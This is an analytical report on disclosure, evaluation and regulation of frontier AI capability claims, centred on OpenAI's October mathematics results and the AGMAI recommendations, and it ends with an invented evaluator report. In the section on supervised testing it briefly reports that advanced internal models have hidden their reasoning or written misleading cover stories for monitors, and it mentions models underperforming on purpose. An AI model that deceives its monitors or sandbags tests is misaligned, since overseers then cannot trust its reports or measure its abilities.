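A company can give outsiders much better evidence without releasing its model. The most detailed public list of what to disclose comes from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine mathematicians who include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. According to AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, OpenAI had approached some members about an external advisory board, and they agreed with OpenAI to form an independent group instead. Members are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions.

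AGMAI asked mathematicians how AI companies should release results and received over 600 replies. It published its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on September 29, a week before OpenAI's October release. The table compares the recommendations with what OpenAI then supplied.

| Disclosure | What it would settle | What AGMAI requested | What OpenAI supplied in October |
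|---|---|---|---|
| Number of problems and attempts | The success rate, and how much of it came from repeated tries | The number of failures on problems of comparable difficulty, and how the company chose the problems | A total of about 4,000 problems, and a statement that most results came from one prompt to one agent |
| Full prompts | Whether the prompter supplied any of the ideas | The prompts for each result | Prompts for ten results |
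| Computing cost | The budget needed to get such a result | The time and estimated cost for each result | An average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing |
| Record of human changes | How much of the result is the editor's work | Nothing separate, though early drafts would show many changes | None announced |
| Comparison model on the same tasks | How hard the tasks are for AI, and how far ahead the new model is | Nothing in the steps for an initial release | None announced |
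| Raw outputs | What the system wrote before anyone cleaned it up | A summary of the reasoning, with the initial outputs "strongly encouraged" | Summaries of the reasoning for ten results |

The count of ten prompts comes from Leech and colleagues. OpenAI mentioned only the reasoning summaries in its announcement and called the model just "an internal frontier model", although AGMAI had asked for its name.

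The first row matters most and takes the least effort, since the company only has to publish two numbers. AGMAI's wording omits the number of attempts at each problem, and the phrase "comparable difficulty" lets the company decide which failures count. OpenAI reported all of its roughly 4,000 problems. If it had judged only 1,000 of the failures comparable, its success rate would have been 27% instead of 9.3%, a difference of 1.3 logits. A full list of the problems tried would make that judgment unnecessary.

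An average can also mislead. The October release included a proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in part of the region where mathematicians could not previously rule them out. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI said that this proof did not come from its standard procedure. The three-hour average is therefore little guide to what it took to produce one of the most impressive results in the collection. AGMAI's request for the cost of each result would have included the cost of this proof.

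Evaluators would also benefit from a list of which results depend on others, which AGMAI's steps for a release do not include. The October proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers relies on two other new results from the same release. If either is wrong, this proof fails too, so the three results are not independent evidence.

AGMAI asks companies to write proofs in a language such as Lean as far as possible, but somebody must still check that the formal statement expresses the original problem. Nobody had done this for the whole release when Leech and colleagues wrote on October 10. The check can be small. The zeta function paper is 199 pages long, but its formal statement is nine lines and uses a standard definition of the function.

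A record of human changes has to cover each output separately. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* described in general terms how people had helped with "some attempts" in February. An evaluator who doesn't know which attempts those were can't exclude the affected proofs.

Mathematicians had asked for more openness before AGMAI existed. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, asks authors to include a section on the tools and computing resources they used. It warns that companies often announce results through press releases or blog posts without the information needed to evaluate them scientifically.

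### What OpenAI declined to do

AGMAI's first request was that companies "stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models". OpenAI refused, saying it wants to give scientists these capabilities and needs to keep evaluating its internal models to develop the tools. It said it was working to release the model responsibly. It gave no reason in the announcement for leaving out most of the prompts or the initial outputs.

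OpenAI partly followed other recommendations. AGMAI wanted results deposited in repositories that no AI company controls. OpenAI used its own GitHub repository, with rules for recording revisions, and said it was looking at community-hosted alternatives. It also promised better citations and exposition in future releases.

If companies followed AGMAI's first request and stopped testing closed models on open problems, outsiders would lose some of their best evidence of those models' capability. AGMAI objects to this testing because of its effect on mathematics. Wider access to the models would address both that concern and the loss of evidence. According to Capucci's (2026) post about the recommendations, AGMAI later remarks that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to frontier models.

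Another solution, which Harvey (2026) proposes in *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, is for the company to commit to a set of open problems before the test, with every failure counted. A company that wanted to keep its list secret during the test could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the list. When the company later released the list, outsiders could check that it hadn't dropped any problems. It would have to register every list it tested, because otherwise it could commit to ten lists and reveal only the one on which its system did best.

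### Decisions that a lower bound can support

Some decisions require only evidence that a system can do something. Suppose a regulator demands strict security for any AI system able to find a serious flaw in widely used software. One verified flaw, found by the system without help, would trigger the rule, even if the company hid a hundred failures. A 1% success rate can still be dangerous when someone can test each result automatically, since 300 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success.

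Whether human help matters depends on the risk. An unreleased model's users are the company's own experts, who have its best harness and a large computing budget. To decide how to secure and monitor internal use, the regulator should therefore consider what these experts can do with the model. Before a public release, the regulator also needs to know what less skilled users could do with it.

Evidence doesn't have to be conclusive to justify a precaution. If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $20 million loss if the danger is real, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 5%. Impressive proofs could justify testing a model's ability to attack computer systems, even though they don't measure that ability. In their declaration, Alper and colleagues warn against the stronger inference companies make when they present success on particular mathematical tasks as a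 measure of general reasoning.

A lower bound on capability can't show that a system is below a danger threshold. A system with ten modest published results may be able to do much more, and its developer may have decided not to publish anything alarming. To declare the system safe, a regulator needs an upper bound, which has to come from recorded failures. If the system fails all of 59 independent attempts at a type of task, the regulator can conclude with 95% confidence that its success rate on that type of task is below 5%.

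Like any limit based on failures, this one holds only for the elicitation used in the test, and only if the system was trying. If a better harness later adds 2 logits, a 5% success rate becomes 28%. The regulator therefore has to set the threshold well below the dangerous level, or make sure the testers used the best methods available.

Lower bounds are also a poor basis for choosing between two systems or deciding whether one is reliable enough to buy. A company looking for software that works 95% of the time learns very little from a demonstration that it worked once.

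Companies could also avoid rules based on published results by publishing nothing. Regulators can avoid this problem by tying duties to something companies must report anyway. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Computing power is only a rough guide to capability, but regulators can use it to decide which models to test.

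### Four levels of access

The table compares what evaluators can do with different kinds of access. The margins of error are 95% intervals from the Rasch model, for questions of known difficulty that the system has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What this can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Check the published work and give public models the same tasks | A lower bound on what the system and its helpers can do | Failures, number of attempts and human help |
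| A few queries | Ask about 16 calibrated questions | Ability on that kind of question, to within about one logit either way | Long tasks, other subjects and better elicitation |
| Full queries | Give hundreds of tasks, repeat them and vary the harness | Ability under the tested conditions, to within 0.2 logits with 400 questions | Whether the company has a stronger version, and whether safeguards hide some abilities |
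| Supervised internal testing | Test unreleased versions with fewer safeguards, and read the system's reasoning and the company's logs | The best available evidence for an upper limit | Whether the system is hiding something, and whether the company is |

The biggest improvement comes from moving from the first level to the second, because the evaluator gets to choose the questions. With a few queries, an evaluator can also learn more about results that a company has already published, such as whether the model behind October's 372 results reliably solves certain problems or has the same small chance on every one. The evaluator could pick 20 of the 372 at random and have the model retry each one once. A model that reliably solves them would get all 20 right, while a model with a 9.3% chance on each would get about two.

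Based on Leech and colleagues' rough estimates, this check would cost between $2,000 and $20,000. OpenAI could run it with an observer present, so the evaluator would not need direct access to the model. The check would have to use a copy of the model saved before the results came out, with no web access.

An evaluator who can query a system freely can use most of the methods in the earlier sections, including repeated attempts and several wordings of each question. But the evaluator can usually reach only the version the company sells. The company's internal version may be stronger, and the public version may refuse questions it could answer.

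Supervised testing inside the company can remove those obstacles, and the evaluator could even count the failed attempts in the company's logs, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Mills' sources say the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them, so evaluators at this level shouldn't treat the reasoning they read as a complete record. They also depend on the company for access, which may make them reluctant to publish criticism.

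### What evaluators and regulators do now

METR mostly works at the third and fourth levels, by agreement with the companies. For its August 2025 report on GPT-5, OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning and answered a checklist of questions about how the model was developed. METR estimated the model's time horizon at a little over two hours and argued that this was too short for the model to pose the catastrophic risks METR was studying, such as greatly speeding up AI research without human control.

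This was an argument from an upper limit, and METR could not have made it from published outputs. METR needed a fixed set of tasks, a record of the failures, and some assurance that the model wasn't underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the report before METR published it. The same argument gets harder to make as models improve, because they approach the level of concern and solve nearly all the available tasks.

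The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the government's standards agency, has relied on voluntary agreements for access to unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these in August 2024, when the center was called the AI Safety Institute. Those agreements provided for access to major new models before and after release.

The center also used IRT in its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. It combined results from several benchmarks into one estimate of ability and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the frontier. The center could choose the tests and run the model as often as it liked, which is impossible with a model known only from a few proofs.

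The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can comply with the AI Act. For models with systemic risk, signatories agree to send the AI Office a report on each model's risks, including how they tested the model and how they elicited its best performance. They also agree to allow a safety margin in case the tests underestimated the model.

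The report has to include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Because the choice is random, the AI Office can be 95% confident that the success rate in an evaluation is at least 55% if all five outputs are correct. It could not conclude this if the company chose the outputs, because they would show only that the model had succeeded five times.

The code also asks for independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified. Its biggest limitation here is that a company must submit the report when it places a model on the EU market, so a model used only for internal research may never be covered. Most of the information also goes to the AI Office, not to the public.

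### Objections to wider disclosure

Security is the most serious reason to withhold information. A prompt that gets a model to find software flaws could help criminals do the same with another model, and the raw output might describe a flaw that nobody has fixed. For such work, a company could publish the number of tasks and attempts and show the details only to an evaluator bound by confidentiality. This concern applies much less to proofs the company has already published.

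Companies also want to protect trade secrets. A rival could train its own model on detailed records of another model's reasoning, and prompts and harnesses may contain valuable techniques. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it named competitive advantage as one reason for hiding o1's raw reasoning from users. AGMAI's recommendations partly allow for this by accepting a summary of the reasoning. Counts of problems and attempts reveal much less, although a full list of failures could show rivals where a model is weak. A company could delay publishing that list for a few months or give it to an independent body.

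Some disclosures also take work and money. Companies normally keep logs of their own experiments, so the totals should be cheap to produce, but running a comparison model costs more. If one attempt costs between $100 and $1,000, running a public model on 100 randomly chosen October problems would cost between $10,000 and $100,000. This is much less than the millions of dollars OpenAI spent on the Navier–Stokes problem, but a university group might struggle to afford it. Disclosure rules could reasonably require more of large companies.

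If demanding requirements applied only to published results, companies might publish less, and outsiders could end up knowing less than they do now. Requirements that apply to any sufficiently large model would not give companies this reason to withhold results, but regulators would need legal authority to impose them.

### A report on an invented system

An evaluator's report should state the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate, so that readers can recalculate it when new information arrives. In the example below, the company Northgate, its mathematical system Heron, and the comparison model Plover are all invented.

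| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Heron, version of November 3, available only inside Northgate |
| Evidence | 12 published proofs |
| Choice of tasks | Northgate chose 40 open problems and registered the list with a university before the test |
| Attempts | One per problem, according to Northgate; no outsider has checked the logs |
| Conditions | The same published prompt for every problem, with a proof checker, no web access and a limit of two million tokens |
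| Human changes | A mathematician supplied a missing step in 3 proofs; saved drafts show only changes of wording in the other 9 |
| Checking | Lean accepted all 12 proofs, and two outside experts confirmed that the formal statements match the problems |
| Comparison model | Plover, a public model with an ability of 2.0 on a public mathematics scale, tried all 40 problems once under the same conditions and solved 4 |
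| Overlap | Without help, Heron solved 3 of Plover's 4 problems and 6 that Plover failed |
| Success rate without help | 9 out of 40, or 22.5% (95% interval 11% to 38%) |
| Estimated ability | 3.8 (95% interval 1.7 to 7.6), taking Plover's ability as exact |
| Upper limit on capability | None, because a better prompt or a larger budget might produce more |
| Decisions supported | Treat Heron as able to prove some open results, and ask Northgate for supervised testing |
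| Decisions not supported | Declare Heron below a danger threshold, rank it above Plover, or rate its ability in other fields |

The ability estimate comes from the problems that only one of the systems solved. Without help, Heron solved six problems that Plover missed, and Plover solved one that Heron missed, so the estimated difference in ability is the natural logarithm of 6, or 1.8 logits. With only seven such problems, the 95% interval runs from −0.3 to 5.6 logits, so Plover could still be slightly better.

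Plover failed all three of the problems on which a mathematician supplied Heron with a missing step. If the evaluator credited those proofs to Heron as well, the estimated difference would rise to 2.2 logits, with an interval from 0.2 to 6.0, and Heron would appear clearly ahead. The report can therefore rank the two systems only if it counts the assisted proofs as Heron's.

The entry on attempts matters just as much. If Northgate had made as many as ten independent attempts at each problem, Heron's average success rate per attempt could be as low as 2.5%, and the comparison with Plover's single attempts would be unfair. The evaluator should therefore ask to see the logs before asking for more proofs.
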